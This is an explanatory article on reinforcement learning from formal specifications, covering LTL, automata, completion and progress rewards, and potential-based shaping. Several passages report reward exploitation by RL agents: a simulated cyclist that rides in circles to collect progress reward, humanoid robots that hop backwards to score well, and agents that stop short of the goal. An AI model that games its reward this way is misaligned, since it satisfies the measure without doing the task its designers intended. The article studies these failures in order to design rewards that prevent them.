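# Completion Rewards and Progress Rewards in Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications

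## How a formal specification becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a real or simulated environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Usually a programmer writes code that computes the reward. Alternatively, software can derive the reward from a formal specification, which is a statement of the task in a logical language, exact enough that a computer can check whether a given run satisfies it.

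The simplest way to turn a formal specification into a reward is to reward the agent once, when it completes the whole task. An untrained agent seldom gets that far, so it has little to learn from, and many designers therefore reward partial progress too. This often speeds up learning, but the agent may learn to collect the partial rewards without finishing the task.

### The environment and the agent

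The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a set of actions. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function gives the reward for that step. "Markov" means that the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The agent initially knows neither function and has to learn from experience.

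A policy is the agent's rule for acting. For each state it gives a probability to each action. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the eleventh step adds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the return. Because most environments involve chance, an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

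### Why rewards written by hand go wrong

What an agent learns depends on its reward function, and people are not very good at writing reward functions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) looked at ten publications on self-driving cars. In the eight cases where the researchers explained how they had designed their rewards, they had all followed much the same process. They wrote a weighted sum, trained the agent, looked at its driving, and kept changing the weights or terms and retraining until the result seemed satisfactory.

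A reward that survives this process can still fail to capture the intended behavior. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) trained simulated humanoid robots and scored them with the walking and crawling rewards from HumanoidBench, a public set of such tasks. Nine of the 67 trained policies scored above 75%, but two of the researchers watched them and judged all nine unnatural. To rule out training as the cause, the team also scripted policies that hopped along facing backwards or rocked in place, and these earned comparable scores. Only two people rated the trained policies, but hopping backwards is clearly unnatural.

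Better tuning cannot remove a deeper difficulty, which Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) illustrate with a small example in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*. An agent should reach a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as a collision with a wall. It has two actions. The first always takes it through a bad state for one step and then on to the goal. The second has probability 1 − p of taking it to the goal without entering a bad state, and probability p of leaving it in a bad state for ever. Only the second action can succeed, so it is the right choice for any p below 1.

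Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. Passing through a bad state once gives a penalty of r, and staying in one for ever gives r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5r. If p = 0.1, the expected penalty for the second action is 0.5r, and any r above 0.16 makes it the better choice. If p = 0.3, the expected penalty is 1.5r, which is more than the first action's penalty of r, so no penalty, however large, produces the right behaviour. The reward adds up visits to bad states, but the task depends only on whether the agent ever visits one. Littman and colleagues concede that the example is a bit contrived, but they report the same effect in larger environments. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows more generally that for some pairs of environment and task, no Markov reward function expresses the task.

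In a logical language, the same task takes one line, "not bad until goal", which stays correct whatever p is. This is the main attraction of specifications. However, a specification constrains only what it mentions. For example, "reach the far end without falling" is exact, but a humanoid robot that hops backwards satisfies it.

### A task as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL), the best-known language for such specifications, comes from software verification. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) wanted to prove properties of programs such as operating systems, which run continuously and have no final output to check. He based his account on two notions, invariance (a property holds throughout the run) and eventuality (if one thing happens, another will follow later). These became the LTL operators "always" and "eventually".

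An LTL formula is true or false of a sequence of time steps, each labeled with the basic facts that hold at that step. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) gives the exact rules. "Next A" holds if A holds at the following step. "A until B" holds if B holds at some step, now or later, and A holds at every step before that one. The other two operators are defined using "until". "Eventually A" means "true until A", and "always A" means that "not A" never holds.

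One task will serve to show how all this works. It comes from Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*. A robot moves about a grid of cells that contains an orange, a blue and a yellow flag. It should collect the orange and the blue flag, in either order, and never touch the yellow one. Write o, b and y for collecting each flag, ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and U for "until". The formula is:

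(¬y) U ((o ∧ ((¬y) U b)) ∨ (b ∧ ((¬y) U o)))

The robot must not touch yellow until it has taken both orange and blue, in either order.

Strictly, this formula forbids the yellow flag only until the robot has both of the others. If the episode ends at that point, the formula and the English sentence require the same thing. The formula is deliberately limited in this way because nobody can confirm "never touch yellow" at any finite time, since the robot might always touch it on the next step. The formula above can be confirmed, because once the robot has both flags, nothing that happens later can undo its success. Kupferman and Vardi call a finite beginning of a run a good prefix if it guarantees satisfaction however the run continues. A formula is co-safe if every run that satisfies it has a good prefix. Kwon and colleagues use a fragment of LTL whose grammar ensures that every formula is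 co-safe. It allows "next", "until" and "eventually", leaves out "always", and permits "not" only in front of basic facts.

### The formula as an automaton

Software can translate any co-safe formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one to another as it reads input. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, a conference paper of 2019, note that in the worst case the size of the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but that the available tools work well in practice. (Tasks without an end, such as patrolling, need a different kind of automaton.)

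The automaton for the flag task has five states:

- the start, where the robot has neither flag;
- "blue held", where it has taken the blue flag first;
- "orange held", where it has taken the orange flag first;
- the accepting state, where it has both and the task is done;
- the trap, where it has touched yellow too early, and which has no way out.

At each step the automaton reads a label, the set of basic facts that hold at that moment. On most steps the robot is in an empty cell, so the label is empty and the automaton stays in its current state. If the labels are empty, blue, empty and orange, in that order, the automaton stays at the start, moves to "blue held", stays there, and then moves to the accepting state. If they are blue, yellow and orange, it moves to "blue held" and then to the trap, where it stays even when the robot reaches the orange flag.

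A programmer still has to supply a labelling function that turns the raw state of the environment, which may be just the pixels of an image, into facts such as "the robot has just taken the blue flag". If the labels are wrong, the reward will be wrong even when the formula is exact. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for treating this function as a black box, which they consider error-prone.

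### Why the reward needs a memory

Suppose the state of the environment is the cell in which the robot stands. When the robot steps into the cell with the orange flag, it has finished the task only if it had already taken the blue flag, and the state does not include that information. The same step from the same cell should therefore earn the full reward in one run and nothing in another. A Markov reward function cannot do this, because it assigns one value to each combination of state, action and next state. The task needs a non-Markovian reward, which depends on the history.

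*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a robot that should make coffee when its user asks for some. If the robot's state does not record the request, the robot may learn to always make coffee or never make it, depending on how often requests come and how much effort making it takes. Adding a state variable that records whether a request is open fixes this.

The automaton supplies such a variable for any task that it can express. Pairing each environment state with each automaton state gives the product, a larger MDP whose states have the form (cell, stage of the task). When the robot acts, the environment determines the next cell as before, and the automaton then moves according to that cell's label. "In the orange cell, having just completed the set" and "in the orange cell, with only the orange flag" are now separate states, so a reward function can treat them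 differently. The reward is Markov again, and ordinary learning algorithms apply.

The policy can now also send the robot from the same cell to the orange flag at one stage and to the blue flag at another. The training program doesn't have to build the whole product in advance, because it can track the automaton's state during each run. The construction is still commonly used, and *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) relies on it.

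### Completion, progress and shaped rewards

The product determines where a reward can go, but the designer still has to choose the amounts. The simplest choice is a completion reward: 1 for the step that enters the accepting state and 0 for every other step. Ending the episode there matters because, in the construction of Camacho and colleagues, every step that lands in an accepting state earns the reward, so a robot that could stay in one would keep collecting it.

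A progress reward also rewards intermediate steps, so it needs a measure of progress. Kwon and colleagues give each automaton state a distance to acceptance. The accepting state has distance 0. For any other state from which the task is still possible, the distance is the length of the shortest route to acceptance, where a move is longer if fewer labels trigger it. Three basic facts make eight possible labels. Four of them include orange and so take "blue held" to acceptance, a move of length log₂(8/4) = 1. By symmetry, "orange held" also has distance 1. Two of the eight include both orange and blue and would take the start directly to acceptance, a move of length log₂(8/2) = 2. The trap gets a large fixed value, here 15.

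The progress reward for a step is the amount by which the distance falls, or 0 if it does not fall. It applies only to moves that the automaton can never reverse, so the agent cannot earn it repeatedly by going back and forth. The table shows both rewards and their sum on the flag task.

| Move in the automaton | Completion reward | Progress reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
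| Start to one flag held | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One flag held to accepting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Any move into the trap | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Touching the yellow flag carries no fine under any of these rewards. The robot merely loses whatever it could still have earned.

A designer creates a shaped reward by adding terms to a completion reward, or replacing it with other terms, to guide learning. The last column of the table is one example, and the progress reward on its own is another. Camacho and colleagues add a term of the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(state), where Φ, called the potential, is a function that assigns each state a number. This method is called potential-based shaping, and it has a mathematical guarantee that most other added terms lack.

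Judging these rewards requires a standard that does not depend on the reward. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from specifications, uses the natural one, by which the best policy is the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Even the completion reward can rank policies differently. With γ = 0.9, a route that is certain to complete the task on the twentieth step has a return of 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. A risky route that completes it on the fifth step half the time, and otherwise fails, has an expected return of about 0.33, so discounting favours the risky route. With γ = 1, the expected return equals the probability of completion, so the two rankings agree.

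Shaping a reward creates more ways for it to diverge from the specification, so for each shaped reward one has to check whether the policy that earns the most also completes the task. On the flag task, the progress reward alone can fail this check. Kwon and colleagues calculate that a robot that takes the blue flag and then runs out of time can earn more than one that collects both flags.

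## Why a reward given only at completion slows learning

A completion reward avoids this fault, because a robot that takes one flag and then runs out of time earns nothing. But it slows learning. The agent has no signal to learn from until it first completes the task. After that, the value of the reward spreads back to earlier steps only gradually, and discounting shrinks it along the way.

### Before the first success

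Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the parameters θ of the policy, such as the weights of a neural network. After a batch of runs, the algorithm makes the update

θ ← θ + η × average of [G ∇log π(a | s)]

Here ∇log π(a | s) is the change in the parameters that makes action a more likely in state s, G is the return that followed the action, and η is the step size. Actions that led to high returns become more likely. If no run completed the task, every G is 0, so the update is 0 and the policy does not change. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) proves more generally that the expected update shrinks towards zero as rewards become rarer.

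Q-learning works differently but has the same problem. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. If all the estimates start at 0 and the reward r is 0, the bracket is 0. Ten thousand failed runs leave every estimate at 0, and the agent still has no reason to prefer one action to another.

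Language models rewarded only for correct answers have the same problem. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Save the Good Prefix* that if every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. Yet of 3,000 wrong answers they sampled during training, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error.

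In another experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of 30 competition problems, then continued from the correct opening steps of its failed attempts. At least one continuation succeeded on each of eight problems where all 32 original attempts had failed. The model got 32 continuations from each opening, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Even so, a completion reward gives those openings the same 0 as an answer that is wrong from the first line.

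### How long the first success takes

Consider a lock that opens after n correct choices in a row, each between two options, where any error sends the agent back to the start. Let E(n) be the average number of choices that an agent choosing at random needs to open it. The agent first has to get n − 1 choices right, which takes E(n − 1) on average, and then makes one more. Half the time that choice is wrong and it has to start again. So

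E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + ½E(n), which gives E(n) = 2E(n − 1) + 2.

Since E(0) = 0, the values from E(1) onward are 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, and in general E(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. A lock with 10 choices takes 2,046 on average, and one with 20 takes 2,097,150.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a model earned a reward only if it produced an entire sequence without a mistake. GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), another standard algorithm, made progress on the shorter sequences but did much worse as the length rose from 7 to 10. Without its usual penalty for drifting from a reference policy, GRPO still made errors in 66.6% of sequences at length 7 and learned nothing meaningful beyond length 8.

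The exponential growth in the lock comes from searching at random, however. With the same reward, an agent makes at most one mistake at each position if it can see how many choices it has got right so far, remembers what it has tried, and always heads for an untried option. With n = 10, the failed runs take at most 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 choices and the successful run takes another 10, or 65 in total. This assumes that the lock always responds in the same way. Many practical algorithms explore by adding random noise to the agent's actions, which Cho and Tran say is often not enough when rewards are sparse.

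### After the first success

If a simple Q-learning agent updates its estimates in the order it took the steps, it learns only the last choice from its first successful run. That choice earns the reward, so its estimate rises. Every earlier choice led to a state whose estimates were still 0, so the estimates for those choices don't change. The agent can now get the last choice right, which makes the next success about twice as likely, and from that success it learns the second-to-last choice.

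*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) calculates how many samples this process takes for a chain of states whose size depends on two lengths, n₁ and n₂. With the task reward alone, learning takes at least 2ⁿ¹ − 1 samples on average, which is 1,023 if both lengths are 10. A shaping reward that the algorithm builds from its first success removes the slow backward spread, but the agent still has to wait for that success, so the minimum only falls to 512. A bonus for exploring new states reduces the number of samples to 220, and combining the bonus with shaping reduces it to at most 22.

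Value also takes time to spread when the environment's dynamics are fully known. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) analyses value iteration, which updates every state in each sweep. If reaching the goal earns a reward of B and the discount factor is γ, then after k sweeps a state d steps from the goal has the value γᵈ⁻¹B if d is at most k, and 0 otherwise. In the paper's example, the start is eight steps from the goal, so the agent needs eight sweeps before it can find its way. Adding rewards at two subgoals along the route cuts this to three sweeps, because the next reward is then never more than three steps away. The proof assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes, that every route passes the subgoals in the same order, and that the agent can visit each subgoal only once.

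The factor γᵈ⁻¹ in this formula comes from discounting. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth about 0.00003, which errors in a neural network's estimates can easily hide. Raising γ to 0.99 increases that value to 0.37, but it also makes good and bad actions harder to tell apart. An action that wastes two steps lowers the value by 2% with γ = 0.99, compared with 19% with γ = 0.9. With γ = 1, wasted steps don't lower the value.

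### When intermediate rewards help

Suppose a task has four subgoals in a fixed order, and an untrained agent gets from each to the next in 10% of attempts. It completes all four in 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, of its episodes, so if it is rewarded only at completion, its first reward takes about 10,000 episodes. If the agent could learn each stage separately and then repeat it reliably, each stage would take about 10 episodes, or 40 in total.

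The second figure is idealised because it assumes that the agent masters a stage after one success and never fails at it again. If the agent still failed 10% of the time on each stage it had learned, the total would be about 47 episodes. If each stage took 50 successes to learn, the total would be about 2,000. Even that is well below the 10,000 episodes needed for a first completion, and the agent would still have most of its learning to do after that completion.

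Liu and colleagues prove that a completion reward slows learning in a tree of H choices, each with two options, where only one path is correct. The number of attempts needed to learn the path grows at least as fast as 2ᴴ/H with a completion reward, but roughly in proportion to H with credit for the correct opening steps. Their proof is for one standard update rule and relies on the first error always being identified correctly. In their experiments, a separate model had to find the first error. On a test set of 1,700 wrong solutions, this model placed it too late 7.3% of the time, which would have rewarded a wrong step.

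Intermediate rewards can also keep an agent from exploring irrelevant parts of its environment. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is at one end. Without guidance, the agent has to search nearly the whole maze, but a good shaping term lets it ignore half. How much exploration it avoids depends on how closely the shaping term approximates the true value of each state.

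It is less clear that step-by-step rewards help with anything besides exploration. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) finds no inherent statistical gap between rewarding each step and rewarding only the outcome, provided the data already cover the relevant situations. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must collect their own data, and gives an algorithm that learns from outcomes alone with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the length of the run. One condition is that a single distribution over states and actions can cover what all policies would visit. The lock meets this condition because it has only n positions, but the tree doesn't because every sequence of choices leads to a new state.

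Chen and colleagues also found an exception. In one two-step problem, an agent that knows how the environment works still needs exponentially many samples to learn from outcome rewards, but the problem is easy with a reward for each step. The outcome reward gives only the total, so the agent can't tell how much each step contributed. This should matter less for a completion reward from a known automaton, because the program can identify which move earned it.

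In early experiments, intermediate rewards sped up learning. Zhai and colleagues trained an agent on a small Pacman game, in which it had to eat all the food before a ghost caught it. After 1,000 training games, an agent rewarded only for the final result won 0.6% of games, while one that also earned 1 for each piece of food won 78.0%. By 2,500 games, their win rates were nearly equal, at 96.0% and 98.4%. But when the agent also earned 1 for every step it survived, it won only 12.9%, because it concentrated on dodging the ghost.

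*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) separates how often a reward is given from what it is given for. The agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back to the start, so it must probe for the path and remember what it finds, much as in the lock. The table gives the success rates of RetNet, one of the five neural networks with memory that the paper tests, averaged over ten training runs. The exploration bonus rewards observations that differ from those earlier in the episode.

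| Reward | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Completion only | 16% | 56% |
| With 0.1 for forward progress on the path | 75% | 61% |
| With small payments for re-entering known cells | 7% | 55% |
| With a small penalty for stepping off the path | 0% | 55% |

Rewards for re-entering known cells came about as often as the progress rewards, yet success fell. Frequent rewards therefore don't help unless they reward something the task needs. The penalty was only 1/128 per step, and an agent that knew the path would never incur it. But with the penalty and no bonus, every network ended with a success rate of zero, probably because an untrained agent meets the penalty long before its first success and so learns to stop exploring. The type of network also limited success. The GRU, an older type, reached just 31% with the progress reward.

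### A limit that no reward removes

For some specifications, no choice of reward can guarantee success after a fixed amount of training. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, study when an algorithm can be guaranteed to learn, with high probability, a policy close to the best one. The number of training steps may depend on the required accuracy and confidence and on the size of the environment, but not on its unknown transition probabilities. They prove that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. This is true of "A holds now and at the next step", but not of "eventually reach the goal" or of the flag formula without a deadline.

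Their explanation uses two environments that look alike. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions, and usually nothing happens when it takes either. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal with a small probability p, and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. In the second, the actions are swapped. Until the agent sees one of these rare moves, it can only guess which environment it is in. To keep the chance of a wrong answer below δ, it needs at least

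log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

steps. For δ = 0.1, that is 161 steps if p = 0.01 and about 16,000 if p = 0.0001. The agent doesn't know p, so no fixed number of steps is enough for every case.

The argument is based on counting what the agent has observed, not on rewards, so it still applies when progress rewards are added. It rules out a guarantee that covers every environment, but agents may still succeed in the environments people actually use. Yang and colleagues list ways to recover a guarantee, such as setting a deadline or knowing the smallest transition probability in advance.

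Another option is to change the objective slightly, for instance by discounting. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes several rewards built from automata as proxies for the formula. Their best policies are guaranteed to match the formula's best policy only in a limit that the parameters never reach. This matters most for tasks that never end.

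### Methods that keep the completion reward

An agent can often learn faster without a progress reward if the training program makes better use of the automaton. One method, counterfactual experience, comes from work on reward machines, which are automata that output rewards. When the robot in the flag task steps into the orange cell, its movement doesn't depend on which flags it already has. The program can therefore work out what the same step would have meant at each unfinished stage:

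- at the start, the automaton would move to "orange held", with a reward of 0;
- at "blue held", it would move to the accepting state, with a reward of 1;
- at "orange held", it would stay where it was, with a reward of 0.

The program stores all three as experiences, so the completion reward can enter the training data before the robot has ever held both flags. Q-learning can then spread its value back to earlier steps. The method assumes that the program knows the automaton, that the labels are correct, and that the environment behaves the same way at every stage. The algorithm must also be able to learn from experience its current policy did not produce, as Q-learning can. However, the robot still has to find the orange flag by itself. Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, note that these extra experiences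 do not directly guide the agent through the environment.

Hindsight relabelling lets a policy learn from failed runs. If a robot aims for one point and ends up at another, the program stores the run again as though the second point had been the target. Because the policy takes the target as an input, practice at reaching the wrong points helps it reach the right one. The program must describe goals in the same terms as states. Olivieri and colleagues observe that automata usually lack this structure, because a label is simply true or false. In their 2026 method, the condition is a formula about the robot's coordinates, such as being within a distance r of a point, so the program can substitute a different point. They report that combining relabelling with counterfactual experience gives better results than counterfactual experience alone on continuous control tasks with complex goals.

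Bagatella and colleagues use the automaton to direct exploration. Their method starts with optimistic transition probabilities, under which the agent can move from any automaton state to any neighbouring one in a single step. It uses these probabilities to calculate a value for each automaton state, and gives the agent a bonus for moving to states of higher value. During training, it updates the probabilities to match the transitions the agent achieves, which lowers the value of routes that look short in the automaton but are hard in the environment. The bonus is a form of potential-based shaping, so under certain conditions on discounting it leaves the best policy unchanged. The method needs the automaton in advance, and its early guidance is only as good as the routes in the automaton.

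The last approach is to learn each edge of the automaton as a separate skill, such as "reach the blue flag without touching yellow", and then choose a sequence of skills that leads to acceptance. Each skill has its own completion reward, which comes much sooner than the reward for the whole task. The figure of 40 episodes comes from a method based on this idea. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which splits tasks in a similar way but without automata, gives an informal argument for the benefit: if a task takes T steps and each high-level decision covers K of them, the high-level policy has only T/K decisions to learn.

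For this to work, the agent must be able to practise each skill from the states where the previous one ends, and skills that work well individually must also work well together. But if there are two blue flags, a skill trained to reach the nearest one may leave the robot far from the orange flag, or unable to reach it at all. Cho and Tran object that methods of this type use up samples on training the skills beforehand, and that an agent restricted to whole skills may miss the best policy.

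## The cyclist that rode in circles, and shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding a progress reward is simpler than any of these methods, but it can change which policy is best. A well-known early case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a goal 1,000 metres from the start. As a formula, the task is (¬fallen) U goal.

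### The bicycle

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes how the agent learned to balance without a progress reward. The only reward was a punishment for falling over, after which the bicycle went back to its starting point. At each time step the agent received the bicycle's angle of lean, the speed and acceleration of the lean, the angle of the handlebars and the speed at which they were turning. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. The simulation copied a real bicycle except for its vertical front fork, which simplified the equations but made the task harder for the agent.

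In the first 151 runs that Randløv plots, the longest ride was 7 metres. On average, an agent fell about 500 times before it learned to balance, and training stopped once it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. One punishment per run was enough because an untrained agent falls almost at once, so it learned something from every early run. The algorithm also kept a record of recent choices. When the bicycle fell, it applied the punishment to all of them, most strongly to the latest. The punishment therefore didn't have to spread back one step per run, as it does in simple Q-learning.

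Neither advantage helps with a distant goal. A rider that falls within 7 metres never gets near a point a kilometre away, and one that balances but steers at random will seldom find it. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added a reward for progress towards the goal. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) calls this an intuitive signal, but the reward unintentionally made the agent ride in circles.

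In a full circle, the bicycle moves toward the goal as much as it moves away. Circling could produce a net reward only because the agent gained more for approaching the goal than it lost for moving away. It could collect the difference on every lap without ever reaching the goal, which makes the cyclist an early case of reward exploitation.

Randløv and Alstrøm eventually solved the combined task with one neural network that kept the balance and another that steered towards the goal. Dividing the work makes each part easier to learn, but it does not by itself stop the agent from gaining reward by riding in circles. To prevent that, the reward function must subtract as much for moving away from the goal as it adds for moving towards it.

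### Why going back and forth can earn more

A smaller example shows the sums involved. A robot stands in a corridor, two steps from a goal. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the run, and γ = 0.9. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal, and nothing for a step away. If the robot walks straight to the goal, its first step earns 1 and its second earns 2, so the return is

1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

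If it steps forward, steps back and repeats this forever, it earns 1 on every other step:

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The best policy under this reward never reaches the goal. Raising the goal reward above 3.74 would fix the example, but this threshold rises steeply with γ, to almost 49 at γ = 0.99. Designers often raise γ so that distant rewards count for more, but this also makes endless loops more valuable.

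### Added rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping avoids this problem in every environment. The designer picks a potential Φ, which can be any function of the state, and adds the following to the reward for each step from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the added reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

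To prove this, take a run that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The terms in Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, and so do all the later ones. After n steps only two terms remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to 0 as the run continues. The shaped return is therefore the ordinary return minus Φ(s₀).

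The agent cannot choose the state it starts in, so every policy loses the same amount. Because the terms cancel within each run, the result doesn't depend on the environment's probabilities. It also holds from any starting state, so the best action in each state stays the same. This shaping also leaves the difference in expected return between any two policies unchanged, so a nearly optimal policy stays exactly as close to optimal as it was.

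In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. A step from distance 2 to distance 1 now earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and the step back earns 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8. The last step earns 1 from the potential and 1 for reaching the goal. The table compares the returns under the three rewards.

| What the robot does | Goal reward only | With a bonus of 1 per step forward | With Φ = −distance |
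|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the goal | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Steps forward and back forever | 0 | 5.26 | 2.0 |
| Stands still forever | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The difference between 2.9 and 2.0 is 0.9, the true return for reaching the goal. Standing still earns 0.2 per step, which adds up to 2.0 over an endless run, the same total as any other behavior that never reaches the goal.

Since Φ can be any function of the state, bad advice cannot change the best policy. Jiang and colleagues use this to turn rough advice, written as an LTL formula, into a potential. In one example, a cleaning robot works in a building where rubbish appears more often near people. The advice is to always keep a person in view, but a robot that always obeyed would let rubbish pile up elsewhere. Their version of shaping is for tasks where the agent maximizes its average reward per step, without discounting. Because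 the potential depends on the action as well as the state, the agent has to add it back to its learned values before choosing an action. In their experiments with imperfect advice, the agent still learned the optimal policy with shaping, and did so faster than without it. A method that blocked every action against the advice failed to find that policy.

The potential can also depend on the stage of the task, because the product's state includes the automaton's state. This makes it possible to compute a potential from the specification itself.

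### Why other bonuses carry no such guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved that the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is necessary in a limited sense. Any added reward without this form makes the wrong policy best in some environment with some original reward, but it may still be harmless in the designer's environment.

Whether the corridor bonus changes the best policy depends on the choices available to the robot. If the robot can only move forward, the bonus does no harm because the robot has no other option. The bonus does change the best policy if the robot still can't go back but can take a shortcut from its starting point to the goal in a single step. The shortcut's true return is 1, against 0.9 for walking. With the bonus, the shortcut's return is 1 + 1 = 2 and walking's is 2.8, so the robot walks instead. The longer route has the higher return, even without a loop, because it collects the bonus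 twice.

For any other added reward that lacks the potential form, one can construct a similar environment in which the agent prefers the worse route. Two routes lead to the same end state, but the added rewards along them have different discounted totals. If the route with the smaller added total has a slightly larger true reward, it is the better route, but the agent prefers the other.

Assumptions about the environment can make up for the lack of a guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Zhai and colleagues assume one visit per subgoal, and Kwon and colleagues consider only irreversible moves. Both assumptions rule out loops, but an agent may still do better by stopping early or taking a longer route.

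It is also easy to get the form slightly wrong. A designer who notices the back-and-forth problem might subtract 1 for each step away from the goal. Going back and forth then earns only 0.53, compared with 2.8 for walking to the goal, so the fix works in the corridor. But this reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which leaves out the discount factor γ. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) stress in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the formula must contain the same discount factor as the learning algorithm.

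To see why, consider a different potential, with 5 in the cell next to the goal and 0 at the goal. Without the γ, waiting in that cell earns 5 − 5 = 0 at every step, while finishing earns 1 + 0 − 5 = −4, so the best policy is to wait forever. With the γ, waiting earns −0.5 at every step, for a discounted total of −5. Finishing still earns −4, so it is better by 1, the reward for reaching the goal.

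### End states and time limits

The proof assumed that the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows. If an episode ends after n steps, the term can be nonzero, and its value can differ between endings. Setting the potential to zero in every state where an episode can end, including failure states, fixes this.

Suppose a pit lies beside the last stretch of the corridor, one step from the goal. When the robot tries the last step, it reaches the goal with probability 0.4 and falls into the pit with probability 0.6, which ends the run. Falling carries no penalty, so the robot should always try. Its expected true return is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if it tries and 0 if it never does.

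If the designer leaves the potential of the pit at −1, its distance from the goal, the first step earns 1.1 as before. The second earns 2 if it succeeds and 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 if the robot falls. The expected return is

1.1 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 1.87

That is less than the 2.0 for standing still forever, so the best policy under the shaped reward is never to try. If the potential in the pit is 0, a fall earns 1 instead of 0.1. The expected return from trying then rises to 2.36, and trying is again better by 0.36.

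With this correction, the robot earns 1 for falling into a pit. The same potential had given it small rewards for being far from the goal, and this final reward completes the cancellation. A designer who reads through the rewards step by step may find this odd, but removing the final reward because it looks like a reward for failure would bring the fault back.

Time limits leave a remainder in the same way. With Φ = −distance, a robot that runs out of time near the goal ends with a higher shaped return than one that runs out of time far away, even though both have failed. If the task has a real deadline, running out of time is an end state and its potential should be zero. The agent's state should also include the time left, because otherwise the same state would sometimes be an end state and sometimes not. If the limit exists only to restart training runs, the program should keep the potential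 and let the algorithm estimate the return that would have followed if the run had continued.

With γ = 1, the remainder does not shrink as the run gets longer, so the argument works only if runs eventually end in states of zero potential.

### Potentials that change during training

Designers don't always know a good potential in advance, and some methods improve it while the agent learns. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) describes one such method, which derives the shaping from the agent's current knowledge, and reports faster learning in grid worlds, Atari games and simple locomotion tasks.

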